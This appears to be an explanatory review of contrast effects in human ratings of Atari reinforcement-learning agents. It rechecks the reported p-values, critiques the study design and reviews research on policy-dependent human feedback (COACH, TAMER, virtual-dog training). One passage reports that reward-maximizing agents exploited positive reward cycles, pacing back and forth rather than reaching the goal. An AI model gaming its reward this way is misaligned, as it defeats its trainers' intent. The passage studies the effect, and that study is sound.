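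Comparing the low and high groups directly gives stronger evidence that the contrast effect faded. If the small differences at 80% were still in the direction of contrast, the low group won about 60% of the pairs, down from nearly 80% in the main study. A drop this large would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. The separate comparisons with the control group are too imprecise to show whether the effect faded, because each changed by only about a tenth.

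### Do the published p-values add up?

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the first clip had no influence. Readers can check the p-values approximately from the published values of U and the group sizes. Such checks often turn up errors. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, checked over 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals by computer. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and one in eight had a mismatch serious enough that it might have changed the conclusion.

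For groups of this size, U follows a bell curve closely when the first clip has no influence. The curve is centred on half the number of pairs, and its standard deviation is

√(n₁ × n₂ × (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / 12)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. At 80% of training, the low and control groups had 39 people each. Half the number of pairs is 760.5, and the standard deviation is about 100. The reported U of 672.5 is 88 below the centre, which is 0.88 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a deviation at least this large 38% of the time, so the p-value should be about 0.38. The published value is 0.054.

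This calculation ignores ties, and a five-point scale produces a lot of them. As McGee (2018), in *Case for omitting tied observations*, explains, ties make the bell curve narrower, so the same U becomes stronger evidence. The square of the standard deviation shrinks by the factor

1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (N³ − N)

where N is the number of people in both groups together and t is the number who gave a particular rating, with the sum running over all the ratings. To bring the p-value at 80% of training down to 0.054, more than nine in ten people would have had to give the same rating.

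The extent of ties can be estimated from the study with the visible score, because Ramesh and colleagues report all three comparisons between its groups. Those comparisons imply that the Kruskal–Wallis statistic would be about 20.6 if no ratings had tied, and the reported value is 25.68. Ties raise this statistic by shrinking the squared standard deviation of the ranks, so they must shrink it by a factor of about 20.6/25.68, or 0.80. This makes each difference about 12% larger when measured in standard deviations. The table applies the 12% to every study, though the true figure will vary somewhat between studies.

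| Study | Comparison | Published p | Recalculated, ignoring ties | Recalculated, allowing for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Worse first, control | < 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Pong | Better first, control | < 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Beam Rider | Worse first, control | < 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Beam Rider | Better first, control | < 0.0001 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| Breakout | Worse first, control | < 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
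| Breakout | Better first, control | < 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Pong, score visible | Worse first, control | < 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Pong, score visible | Better first, control | 0.0687 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Pong, score visible | Worse first, better first | < 0.0001 | 0.00003 | < 0.00001 |
| Pong, 60% of training | Worse first, control | < 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.034 |
| Pong, 60% of training | Better first, control | < 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
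| Pong, 80% of training | Worse first, control | 0.054 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Pong, 80% of training | Better first, control | < 0.063 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Most of the published p-values are too small, even after allowing for ties. The three worst cases outside the main studies are the better agent with a visible score and both comparisons at 80% of training. Their published p-values are just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the recalculated values are far above it.

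Software may explain part of the gap. According to the documentation for version 1.3.0 of SciPy, a free scientific computing library, its Mann–Whitney test by default returned the smaller U and a p-value half the normal size. Every U that Ramesh and colleagues report is the smaller of the two possible values, which is consistent with that default. But they don't name the software they used, and halving the p-value of 0.33 at 80% of training would give about 0.16, still three times the published value.

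That factor of three may come from a statistical correction applied backwards. Each study compares three groups, which makes three possible comparisons, and the usual correction (called a Bonferroni correction) multiplies each p-value by three. If someone halved the p-values and then divided them by three instead, the values for the two comparisons at 80% of training would be about 0.054 and 0.062, almost exactly as published. The value for the better agent with a visible score would be about 0.076, not far from the published 0.0687. This is only a guess, but it would account for every published value except one.

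The exception is the better agent in Beam Rider, with a published p-value below 0.0001. Ties cannot make the p-value that low when U is 499 and the groups have 40 and 34 people. Even in the most favourable case, with all 40 people in the high group giving the same rating, it would be about 0.0006. The published value may be a misprint.

The recalculated values may not be accurate to the last digit either. McGee summarises work by Fay, who tried nine ways of handling ties and found none satisfactory for rating-scale data with only a few distinct values. A p-value of 0.024 in the table is best read as "probably between 0.01 and 0.05".

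The main finding holds regardless of such fine distinctions. All six comparisons in the main studies have recalculated p-values of 0.05 or less and go in the direction expected from a contrast effect. The p-values for the Kruskal–Wallis tests also match their test statistics. Nobody took part in more than one study, so the results from the three games are independent and can reasonably be combined. Even ignoring ties, the combined p-value is about 0.00002 for overrating after a worse agent and 0.0002 for underrating after a better one.

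The evidence for underrating is less secure in any single game. A proper correction multiplies the tie-adjusted p-values by three. The worse agent's effect is then still significant at the 0.05 level in all three games, but the better agent's effect is significant only in Pong, with p-values of about 0.07 in Breakout and 0.08 in Beam Rider.

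## What can such an experiment not show?

The experiment by Ramesh and colleagues gives good evidence that people rate the same play higher after seeing a weak agent than after seeing a strong one. It is less clear how much of that gap is underrating, whether either group was wrong about the play, and whether other clips or raters would give the same result.

### The baseline came from the first clip

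The low and high groups rated the target as their second clip, but the control group's baseline was its rating of a first clip. People may rate a second clip differently just because it comes second. A small model separates this influence from the influence of the earlier agent's skill:

rating = quality + position + context.

Quality (q) is the average rating a clip gets when people see it first. Position (p) is the change that comes from seeing any clip second. Context is the change due to the first agent's skill, which is +L after a weak agent and −H after a strong one. The three groups' average ratings are then

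control = q

low = q + p + L

high = q + p − H.

Subtracting the high group's average from the low group's leaves L + H. The position effect p cancels, so this difference is a fair measure of the total contrast effect. But the low group's average differs from the control group's by p + L, and the high group's differs by p − H. The three averages depend on four unknowns, so they can't determine p, L and H separately.

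Suppose the control group averages 3.0, the low group 3.5 and the high group 2.5. Each row below fits these averages equally well.

| Position effect (p) | Overrating after a weak agent (L) | Underrating after a strong agent (H) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| +0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

In the top row, people rate the agent lower because they are half a point stricter with a second clip, not because of what they saw before. In the bottom row, nobody overrates the agent.

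Research on long series of judgements mostly finds that later ones are kinder, which fits the lower rows of the table. *Save the last dance for me* reports that later performers got higher ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest and in figure skating championships. *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (2023) reports that high-stakes legal decisions became more lenient later in a sequence, even across breaks. If second ratings are kinder in general, the published comparisons make underrating look smaller than it is and overrating look larger. But a series of two clips may be too short for this effect to appear.

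The early caution about extreme marks that Unkelbach and Memmert describe could affect ratings even in a short series. In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, 41 people judged the same gymnastics performance, and those who expected to judge more performances used extreme marks less often. Such caution would lower the control group's first ratings in Breakout, where the moderate agent looked good, and raise them a little in Pong, where it looked slightly below average.

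People would have to rate about half a point more harshly the second time, in all three games, to account for all of the underrating, and there is little evidence that they do. The overrating is easier to account for this way, since people may well be more generous in their second ratings in general.

An older study of lecture ratings gives a reason to check both directions separately. In *Context effects in performance appraisal*, Kravitz and Balzer (1992) had 123 students rate an average lecture after two good lectures, two poor ones or none. Half of the students had already rated the average lecture a week earlier. The field's standard design implied contrast, but two alternative designs suggested contrast after poor lectures and assimilation after good ones. Kravitz and Balzer advised researchers to stop using the standard design. They also found problems with their good-lecture condition,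 so the assimilation is uncertain.

The simplest fix is to compare the other groups with the control group's second rating. All three groups would then be rating their second clip, so clip position would no longer affect the comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues collected that rating, but their published comparisons use only the first. The control group would have just seen a moderate agent, which should cause little contrast with another moderate agent. To check this, researchers could add a group that first watches something unrelated, such as a cooking video. In *Context effects in performance appraisals*, Bravo and Kravitz (1996) instead used a control group with a random context.

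Even the comparison between the low and high groups assumes that position affects both equally. Each clip was a complete game, and a strong Breakout agent takes much longer than a weak one to lose its last ball. The high group may therefore have been more bored by the time the target appeared. Clips of equal length would remove this difference.

### Which rating is the right one?

Ramesh and colleagues call the control group's ratings "ground-truth", a term that usually means the correct answer. These ratings were the first impressions of 34 to 40 people in each study, and nobody checked them against an independent standard.

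The control group's ratings can't all be correct if judged by the game score. The moderate agents earned about half of the top score in every game, yet the control group rated them 2.63 on average in Pong and 4.06 in Breakout. If half of the top score deserves a 3, the group underrated the Pong agent by about 0.4 points and overrated the Breakout agent by about 1.1. A contrast effect that led someone to rate the Breakout agent half a point lower after watching a strong agent would then make that rating more accurate than the control group's.

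The study can still show that some marks are wrong without knowing the correct ones. If two randomly chosen groups give the same play different marks, and a mark is supposed to describe only the play, at least one group must be wrong, though the study can't show which.

The score is also an imperfect measure of how skilful an agent looks. In Breakout, the upper rows of bricks are worth more points. An agent that digs a tunnel through one side of the wall can leave the ball bouncing above the bricks, where it collects points while the paddle does almost nothing. An agent can therefore double its score without looking twice as skilful. Ramesh and colleagues report that an earlier study in their laboratory confirmed that the score indicates skill, and the workers' average ratings did follow the order of the scores. But we can infer little from that order about how much more skilful one agent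 looks than another.

The upper limit of the rating scale can also make equal changes in opinion look unequal. Suppose 20% of a control group would give the target agent a 3, 55% a 4 and 25% a 5, for an average of 4.05. If comparison with a strong agent lowers everyone's opinion of the target by a full point, the average falls by 1.00, to 3.05. If comparison with a weak agent raises everyone's opinion by a full point, the average rises by only 0.75, to 4.80, because people who would have given a 5 cannot go higher. To find out whether people underrate more than they overrate, researchers need targets near the middle of the scale, or a scale with more room at both ends.

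### Did the play look different, or did "good" change its meaning?

Such an experiment can't show whether workers who watched a strong agent thought less of the target's play or only used the rating scale differently. They may have started to reserve "excellent" for play like the strong agent's, and so raised their standards for "good" and "average" too. In the same way, a teacher who moves to a stronger school may start calling an essay "average" that they used to call "good", without thinking any less of it. Alternatively, watching the strong agent may have made the target's missed balls more noticeable, so that its play really looked worse.

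Both explanations predict that a 3 would become a 2, so the experiment can't separate them. Mellers and Birnbaum's analysis of exam marks favoured the explanation that people use the scale differently. Other research suggests that their impressions can change as well. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* cites studies in which context changed how people ranked things by similarity and attractiveness. A change in what the labels mean can't explain a change in ranking, because it can only stretch or compress the scale.

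The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Relatively speaking* (2015), 61 clinicians watched videos of first-year doctors, then scored each doctor and wrote comments. A good performance averaged 5.01 after a poor one and 4.36 otherwise. A borderline performance averaged 2.96 after a good one and 3.55 otherwise. The tone of the comments shifted in the same way, and the researchers took this as a sign that the effect did not come only from difficulty turning impressions into scores.

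This is some evidence that the clinicians' impressions changed, but words of praise are relative too, so "competent" can change its meaning as easily as a rating of 4 can. The topics of the comments did not show a contrast effect, which suggests that the clinicians noticed much the same things but differed in how kindly they judged them.

When people rate specific behaviour, a contrast effect should be harder to explain as a change in how they use the scale's words. In *Effects of previous performance on evaluations of present performance*, 82 people watched two good or two poor lectures and then an average one by the same lecturer. Both their overall evaluations and their ratings of how often the lecturer did certain things showed contrast. But people can still interpret words like "rarely" and "often" somewhat differently.

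For game play, researchers could separate the two explanations by asking for answers in fixed units. After watching a Pong clip with the score hidden, a worker could estimate how many points the agent won by, or predict how many of its next 100 games it would win. A point means the same thing whatever the worker watched earlier, so if workers who had seen a strong agent still gave lower estimates, their impression or memory of the play must have changed.

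A bonus for accurate estimates would also help. If the bonus removed the shift, carelessness would be a likely cause, but if the shift remained, it would look more like an honest mistake. Researchers can't offer the same bonus for rating a clip as "good", because that rating has no correct answer. They could instead pay workers to guess the average rating from people who saw the clip on its own, so that everyone would be estimating the same thing.

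Asking people to choose between clips is the cleanest way to test whether their impressions shifted or only their labels, if the researchers arrange the clips properly. Each person could watch a strong agent, moderate clip A, a weak agent and moderate clip B, and then say whether A or B was better. Other people would see the weak agent before A and the strong one before B. The clip that followed the weak agent would win about half of the time if only the labels had shifted, and more often if the impressions had. Showing a strong agent and then two moderate ones would not work, because the strong agent might make both look worse by the same amount.

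The difference between a change in impressions and a change in wording hardly matters for an agent that learns directly from ratings, because a 2 has the same effect on training whatever caused it. The difference does matter for choosing a fix. Asking for comparisons instead of ratings could avoid a change in wording, but a change in impressions might still affect the training data.

### Can two clips stand for all weak agents?

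Two recordings per skill level is a very small sample. If both recordings of the weak Breakout agent were unusually short or dull, the workers would have been reacting partly to that. Adding more workers would not reveal the problem, because they would all watch the same two recordings.

Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, describe this mistake in studies that use one man and one woman to represent their sexes. If participants treat the two differently, the cause may be their sex or any other difference between them. Wells and Windschitl say that such a study in effect has a sample of one, however many participants it has. In an experiment by Wells, Turtle and Luus, 294 people judged how believable 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults were as witnesses. Believability varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between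 the age groups, so a study with one child and one adult could easily have found either one more believable.

In the Atari experiment, the weak and strong clips raise this problem because the researchers varied them between groups. Wells and Windschitl explain that a stimulus doesn't distort a comparison if it appears in every condition. The low and high groups rated the same kind of moderate play, so a quirk in a target clip would affect both groups, provided each group saw the two target recordings equally often.

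The imprecision of an average difference between two groups has one part that comes from people and another that comes from clips:

standard error = √[2 × (s²/n + c²/m)]

Here n is the number of raters in each group, m is the number of context clips at each skill level, s is how much raters differ, and c is how much the clips differ in their effect on the next rating. Suppose s is 0.8 rating points and c is 0.3.

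| Raters per group | Context clips per level | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 3,500 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 35 | 20 | 0.21 |
| 3,500 | 20 | 0.10 |

Adding 18 clips per level improves the estimate much more than adding 3,465 raters per group. The test is also stricter with few clips, because the researchers have only two of each kind from which to estimate how much clips vary. A difference would have to be at least 4.3 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of the usual two or so.

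In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show the same pattern for a range of designs. When the number of stimuli is small and fixed, adding participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a limit, which can be far below 100%. They cite a review of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

The best reply is that the experiment used three games, each with its own clips. If the quirks of individual clips mattered a lot, the gap between the low and high groups should have varied from game to game, but it was almost the same in all three. This doesn't rule out differences between clips, but it makes it unlikely that two odd clips explain the result. However, the games have a lot in common. Pong and Breakout both involve a paddle and a ball, and every agent learned by the same method.

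Researchers disagree about how many clips would be enough. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* refers to simulations in which detecting smaller effects could take more than 100 stimuli. But in *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that five to ten can be plenty if researchers choose them carefully and report the result for each one. Simonsohn's example is a study of when people find it acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing. On average across 20 stories, people found it more acceptable if the wrongdoing was intentional, but nearly half the stories showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where people may have wanted to help rather than punish.

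Simonsohn's advice suits game clips because many of their possible quirks, such as length, are easy to see and match. Ramesh and colleagues could follow part of it without running a new experiment, by reporting the ratings separately for each recording.

### What can groups of 35 people detect?

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment finds a significant effect when the effect is real. Suppose a strong agent truly lowers the next rating by half a standard deviation, which is 0.4 points if the standard deviation is 0.8. With 35 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/35), or 0.24 standard deviations. The expected result is 0.5/0.24, or about 2.1 standard errors from zero, and a result must be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 0.05 level. Random variation will leave the result below that threshold almost half the time,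 so the power is only about 55%.

The table gives the same calculation for other effects. It ignores differences between clips, so the true power would be lower.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Power with 35 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18% | 251 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 63 |
| 0.7 | 83% | 33 |
| 1.1 | over 99% | 13 |

The six comparisons with the control groups in the main studies correspond to differences of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations, and the gap between the low and high groups to about 1.1. The experiment was therefore large enough to detect contrast overall, but it could easily miss overrating or underrating when each was tested separately. With a correction for three comparisons, the power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation falls to 38%.

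Experiments with small groups also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 35 people per group, an observed difference has to reach 0.47 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5, the significant results will overestimate it by about a third on average.

Detecting a change in an effect takes many more people than detecting the effect itself. Suppose showing the game score cut the underrating from 0.5 standard deviations to 0.25. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, researchers would need about 500 people in each of four groups. These would be a high group and a control group with the score hidden, and the same two groups with it visible. The follow-up studies by Ramesh and colleagues had 34 to 41 people per group, so they could have missed even a large change.

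### Other raters, other agents

The participants were crowdworkers, and researchers often worry that crowdworkers click through tasks without paying attention. The two screening questions came before the clips, so participants never had to show that they had watched the clips.

Few of the 31 people who watched the weak Breakout agent can have been clicking at random. Their ratings averaged 1.16, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Since ratings were whole numbers, 26 people must have given it a 1 and five a 2. Someone clicking at random would choose 3 or more 60% of the time, and nobody in this group did. Ratings of the weak Pong agent were much more spread out, which could mean either carelessness or honest disagreement.

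Carelessness would tend to hide a contrast effect. If a fifth of the workers rated at random, a true shift of 0.6 points would appear as 0.48. Workers who try to guess the study's purpose are a bigger concern. Someone who sees a hopeless agent and then a decent one may suspect that the researchers want two very different ratings, and give them.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the contrast effect. The clinicians in *Relatively speaking* judged work in their own profession and showed one at least as large as the crowdworkers did. But neither group was using its scores to train anyone. The Atari agents were recordings, so ratings could not discourage bad habits or reward progress. Someone trying to teach might use the scale differently.

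The unit of feedback was also unusual. When Ramesh and colleagues write that people underrate an agent's "actions", they mean complete games. A trainer who presses a button after each move judges something much smaller and has less time to think about earlier agents. The experiment does not show whether contrast affects such quick judgements.

It also provides little evidence about beginner agents, because the agent being rated was always moderate or nearly finished. When Bravo and Kravitz asked 207 students to evaluate instructors from written scripts, they found contrast effects in ratings of average and good instructors but not poor ones. If game ratings follow the same pattern, contrast might hardly matter early in training, when almost everything the agent does is poor.

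Contrast between different agents may also not carry over to a single agent that gets better and worse. The lecture experiment with 82 people suggests that it could, since contrast appeared even though the same lecturer gave the good, poor and average lectures. But the quality of the lectures changed abruptly, while a learning agent often improves in small steps.

### A better experiment

A better experiment could answer most of these questions with 1,200 people, a third more than Ramesh and colleagues recruited. Paying them $4.50 each would cost $5,400. Each person would watch four one-minute clips of one game. A computer would randomly draw two different moderate clips, A and B, for each person.

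| Group | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong agent | A | Weak agent | B |
| 2 | Weak agent | A | Strong agent | B |
| 3 | Moderate agent | A | Moderate agent | B |
| 4 | Unrelated video | A | Unrelated video | B |

Everyone sees A second, so its rating gives separate estimates of overrating and underrating without a position effect. Groups 3 and 4 provide two different baselines. If the two baselines are similar, watching a moderate agent has little effect by itself.

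The clips should come from six games, including some without a paddle and ball. For each game, the researchers would record ten weak, ten strong and twenty moderate clips from several separately trained agents. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the paper behind Simonsohn's post, recommends drawing stimuli systematically from different categories, which here could mean different agents and styles of play. None of the clips should come from the original study. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends new stimuli as well as new people, in case the original result depended on the particular stimuli.

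Within each group of 300, a computer would assign 100 people to each of three tasks. The first 100 would rate every clip as soon as it ends, on a scale from 0 to 100 that leaves more room at the top. They would also predict the agent's score in its next game, with a bonus for accuracy. Comparing 100 people with another 100 would give about 94% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, before allowing for differences between clips.

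Another 100 do the same but spend ten minutes on an unrelated task before each moderate clip, to test whether a break weakens contrast. The break should come before the clip, not between watching and rating, because delaying the rating has effects of its own. Becker's (1992) master's thesis, *The effects of rating procedure and temporal delay*, found less contrast when people waited before rating a performance. But *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* reports that delayed ratings of an average lecture moved towards the quality of the lectures that came after it. If the break halved the gap between ratings after weak and strong agents, the experiment would detect the change almost four times out of five.

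The last 100 give no ratings and only say at the end whether A or B was better. They need to be different people from those who give ratings, because anyone who has just given A a 50 and B a 70 will probably choose B to be consistent. In groups 1 and 2 together, 200 people would make this choice. If context changes how play looks, more than half of them should prefer the clip that followed the weak agent, and 200 choices would usually be enough to detect a 60-40 split.

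The researchers could check attention by asking a simple factual question after each clip, such as who won the last point. They should still include everyone in the main analysis, even those who answer wrong. A dull first clip may make some people stop paying attention, and removing them would leave groups that differ in more than what they watched.

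## Is the shift an error, or a way of teaching?

A rating meant to describe one performance shouldn't depend on what came before. But teachers often comment on change instead. A piano teacher might praise a beginner who gets through a piece with three wrong notes, and stop an advanced student who makes the same three mistakes. The teacher hasn't misjudged either performance. Similarly, someone who praises mediocre play after bad play may be encouraging the agent to keep improving.

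People who train virtual animals adjust their feedback to how the animal has been behaving. But the best-known experiment can't show whether they are rewarding improvement or just reacting to the contrast with earlier behavior. Other experiments show that feedback also depends on what people believe an agent can do.

### Training a virtual dog

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told the workers that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

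After every step, the worker moved a slider to punish or reward the dog. The options ranged from a mild electric shock to scolding, doing nothing, praise and finally treats. The researchers recorded each answer as a number from −50 to 50.

Each dog made the trip three times. The researchers had programmed its route, so it wasn't really learning. On the first two trips it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the worker's group. On the third trip every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the groups' feedback for the same first step.

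| Dog's first two trips | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Most workers rewarded the step if the dog had been bad before, and most punished it if the dog had been alright or good. The bad group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both, after correction). MacGlashan and colleagues call this feedback policy-dependent because it depends on how the agent has been behaving as well as on the action.

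The evidence that workers actively rewarded the step is weaker. The mean feedback after the bad dog was far below the median, so some workers must have punished the step quite hard. Feedback in this group was significantly above zero (p < 0.05) only in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in one direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

A simple version of the contrast effect doesn't explain these results. It predicts the harshest feedback after the good dog, because a detour looks worst next to a perfect route. But the harshest feedback went to the alright dog, which had only done the same thing again.

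The paper doesn't state the number of participants, but its statistics suggest about 15 to 25 per group. With 20 per group, the 7.5-point difference between the alright and good groups has a standard error of about 7, so it could easily be due to chance. A larger sample might even show slightly harsher feedback for the good dog than for the alright one. But feedback fell by 28 points from the bad group to the alright group, and the study would probably have detected another drop of that size from alright to good.

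All the workers had also seen an example of a perfect route before they began, so the good group already knew how well a dog could do. This may have weakened the contrast.

### Praise that shrinks and turns into punishment

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles the advantage of an action over the agent's usual behaviour. In symbols,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. V is the average of Q over the available actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one.

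Suppose a dog can walk through the green squares (worth 0), take the detour (worth 6) or take the shortest route (worth 10). The table shows how the advantages change as the dog changes its habits.

| Stage | Green, detour, shortest | V | Advantage of detour | Advantage of shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.6 | +5.4 | +9.4 |
| Improving | 10%, 80%, 10% | 5.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
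| Expert | 0%, 10%, 90% | 9.6 | −3.6 | +0.4 |

A trainer whose feedback equals the advantage praises the beginner warmly for taking the detour, hardly reacts once the detour is a habit, and punishes the expert for it, although the detour is worth 6 throughout. This trainer gives almost no praise even for the shortest route once the dog takes it nearly every time.

MacGlashan and colleagues think this is good teaching. The trainer can stop giving feedback on what the dog has mastered, react most strongly to the biggest changes, and always point the dog towards something better than what it does now.

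However, the advantage doesn't fit the dog experiment perfectly either. It correctly predicts positive feedback after the bad dog and negative feedback after the good one. But the workers punished the alright dog the most, whereas the advantage predicts feedback of about zero for it, because an action that an agent always takes is exactly as good as that agent's average.

The people giving feedback may have been losing patience, since they had already seen the detour twice and the dog had ignored their feedback. Or perhaps they punished any step off the shortest route unless it was a clear improvement. Both explanations are compatible with teaching, but the formula doesn't imply either of them.

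*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this experiment as showing that trainers tend to reward improvement. The experiment does show that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but the reason is less certain. Contrast and the advantage both predict kinder feedback after the bad dog, and neither easily explains the difference between the other two groups.

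Longer training sessions provide some separate evidence. Trainers often give less feedback as an agent improves, as expected if their feedback reflects the advantage, but they could just be tired. Tiredness alone wouldn't explain what happened in one task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), where the trainer gave more feedback again when the agent forgot something it had learned, then almost none once it behaved correctly.

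### An algorithm that expects this kind of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues used the advantage to design a learning algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It is related to the actor-critic method that trained the Atari agents in the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues. In that method, a part of the program, the critic, helps estimate whether each move turned out better or worse than expected. This estimate is a noisy measure of the advantage. If human feedback already resembles the advantage, a person can replace the critic.

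After each piece of feedback f, COACH changes the policy's settings θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, ∇π is the direction to move the settings to make that action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. Praise makes an action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by the probability compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often.

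This rule can tolerate some contrast effects. Suppose an agent chooses left and right equally often, and left deserves feedback of 1 and right deserves 3. A trainer who has just watched a superb agent takes 5 points off both scores, giving −4 and −2. COACH then discourages each action when it occurs, but discourages left more strongly. Because the two probabilities must add up to 1, right still becomes more likely on average.

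Mathematically, a trainer can subtract any amount that doesn't depend on the action, as long as they comment on every step. If they stay silent after some actions, the penalty isn't applied to those actions, which can then look better than they are.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that the original COACH algorithm ignores the discount factor, so it behaves as if distant rewards counted in full. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 2 that arrives ten steps from now is worth only 0.70, so an agent should prefer a reward of 1 now, but COACH would learn to wait for the 2.

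Shah and colleagues proved that a corrected version converges under three kinds of feedback, provided the trainer is consistent. The trainer can give an ordinary reward, label each action right or wrong, or give the advantage. Convergence under all three is useful because nobody knows in advance which kind a trainer will choose.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. People take a moment to react, so the program applied each button press to the action from about 0.2 seconds earlier. The robot learned each of five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes.

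For comparison, they trained the robot with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) says TAMER assumes that feedback is policy-independent, meaning that an action gets the same feedback however the agent usually behaves. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several skills.

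TAMER can unlearn a behavior when the trainer's praise for it shrinks. In one case, the trainer taught a robot to stay still near a ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it with a single press. That was less than TAMER had learned to predict for staying, so it lowered its estimate, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise makes an action more likely.

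The robot trials show that advantage-like feedback can work, but not that ordinary people give it. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports.

### Praise as a message

People can give a dog a biscuit as an incentive or to tell it "that was right". Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which purpose people have in mind. They used a grid of nine squares, with a path up one side and along the top to a house. The other four squares were a garden, which a dog had to avoid.

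Suppose the owner gives the dog a treat for every step towards the house. A dog that understands the treats as messages will go inside, but one that only wants treats should never go in, because it can walk back, perhaps be scolded once or twice, and earn the same treats again. Researchers call a loop that gives a net reward a positive reward cycle. A trainer who thinks of treats as incentives should avoid creating one.

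In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by 24 different dogs. For 36 of the 39, the feedback contained at least one positive reward cycle. If praise is worth 0.5 points and a treat 1 point, a dog that walked the longest loop, up the path and back through the garden, would have earned an average of 1.20 points.

People used praise to mean different things. The two largest groups were 15 people who mostly praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, and 16 who praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. In a repeat of the experiment with 80 people, using purely physical or purely verbal rewards and punishments made no detectable difference.

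Ho and colleagues then had 540 people train virtual dogs or a virtual child that actually learned. Some programs treated feedback as evidence about what the trainer wanted, and people taught these successfully. Others were built to maximize reward, and they learned to stay on the path but often walked back and forth on it instead of going into the house. The trainers could see this, yet they didn't cut their praise to stop it.

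People seem to think of punishment in a similar way. According to *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, they expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

Treating feedback as a message doesn't by itself explain why it should depend on earlier behaviour. If praise means "correct", the same step should always get the same praise. But people usually don't keep telling someone what they already know. Ho and colleagues mention a finding that fits this. When students thought a teacher didn't know how able they were, they took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. When they thought the teacher did know, they did the reverse.

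Two further experiments tested whether praise fades when a dog improves. In the longer one, 41 people trained a dog that got better over four days and then performed perfectly for seven. Praise for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 points a day. On the 12th day it was still 0.43, nearly the value of ordinary praise. A trainer following the advantage would have stopped praising those steps by then. People's feedback seems instead to depend partly on whether a step was right and partly on whether it was better than before.

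People also need to notice an improvement before they can reward it. In the shorter experiment, with 37 people, ratings of the dog's ability correlated at 0.95 with its true ability, but ratings of its improvement correlated at only 0.44 with the true daily change. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives 0.85 for improvement. In the longer experiment, the correlation for improvement was 0.49, which suggests that 0.44 is closer to the truth.

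### Could the agent manage it again?

Suppose a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A person should prefer the cliff road if the driver is superb, but the inland road if the driver is clumsy.

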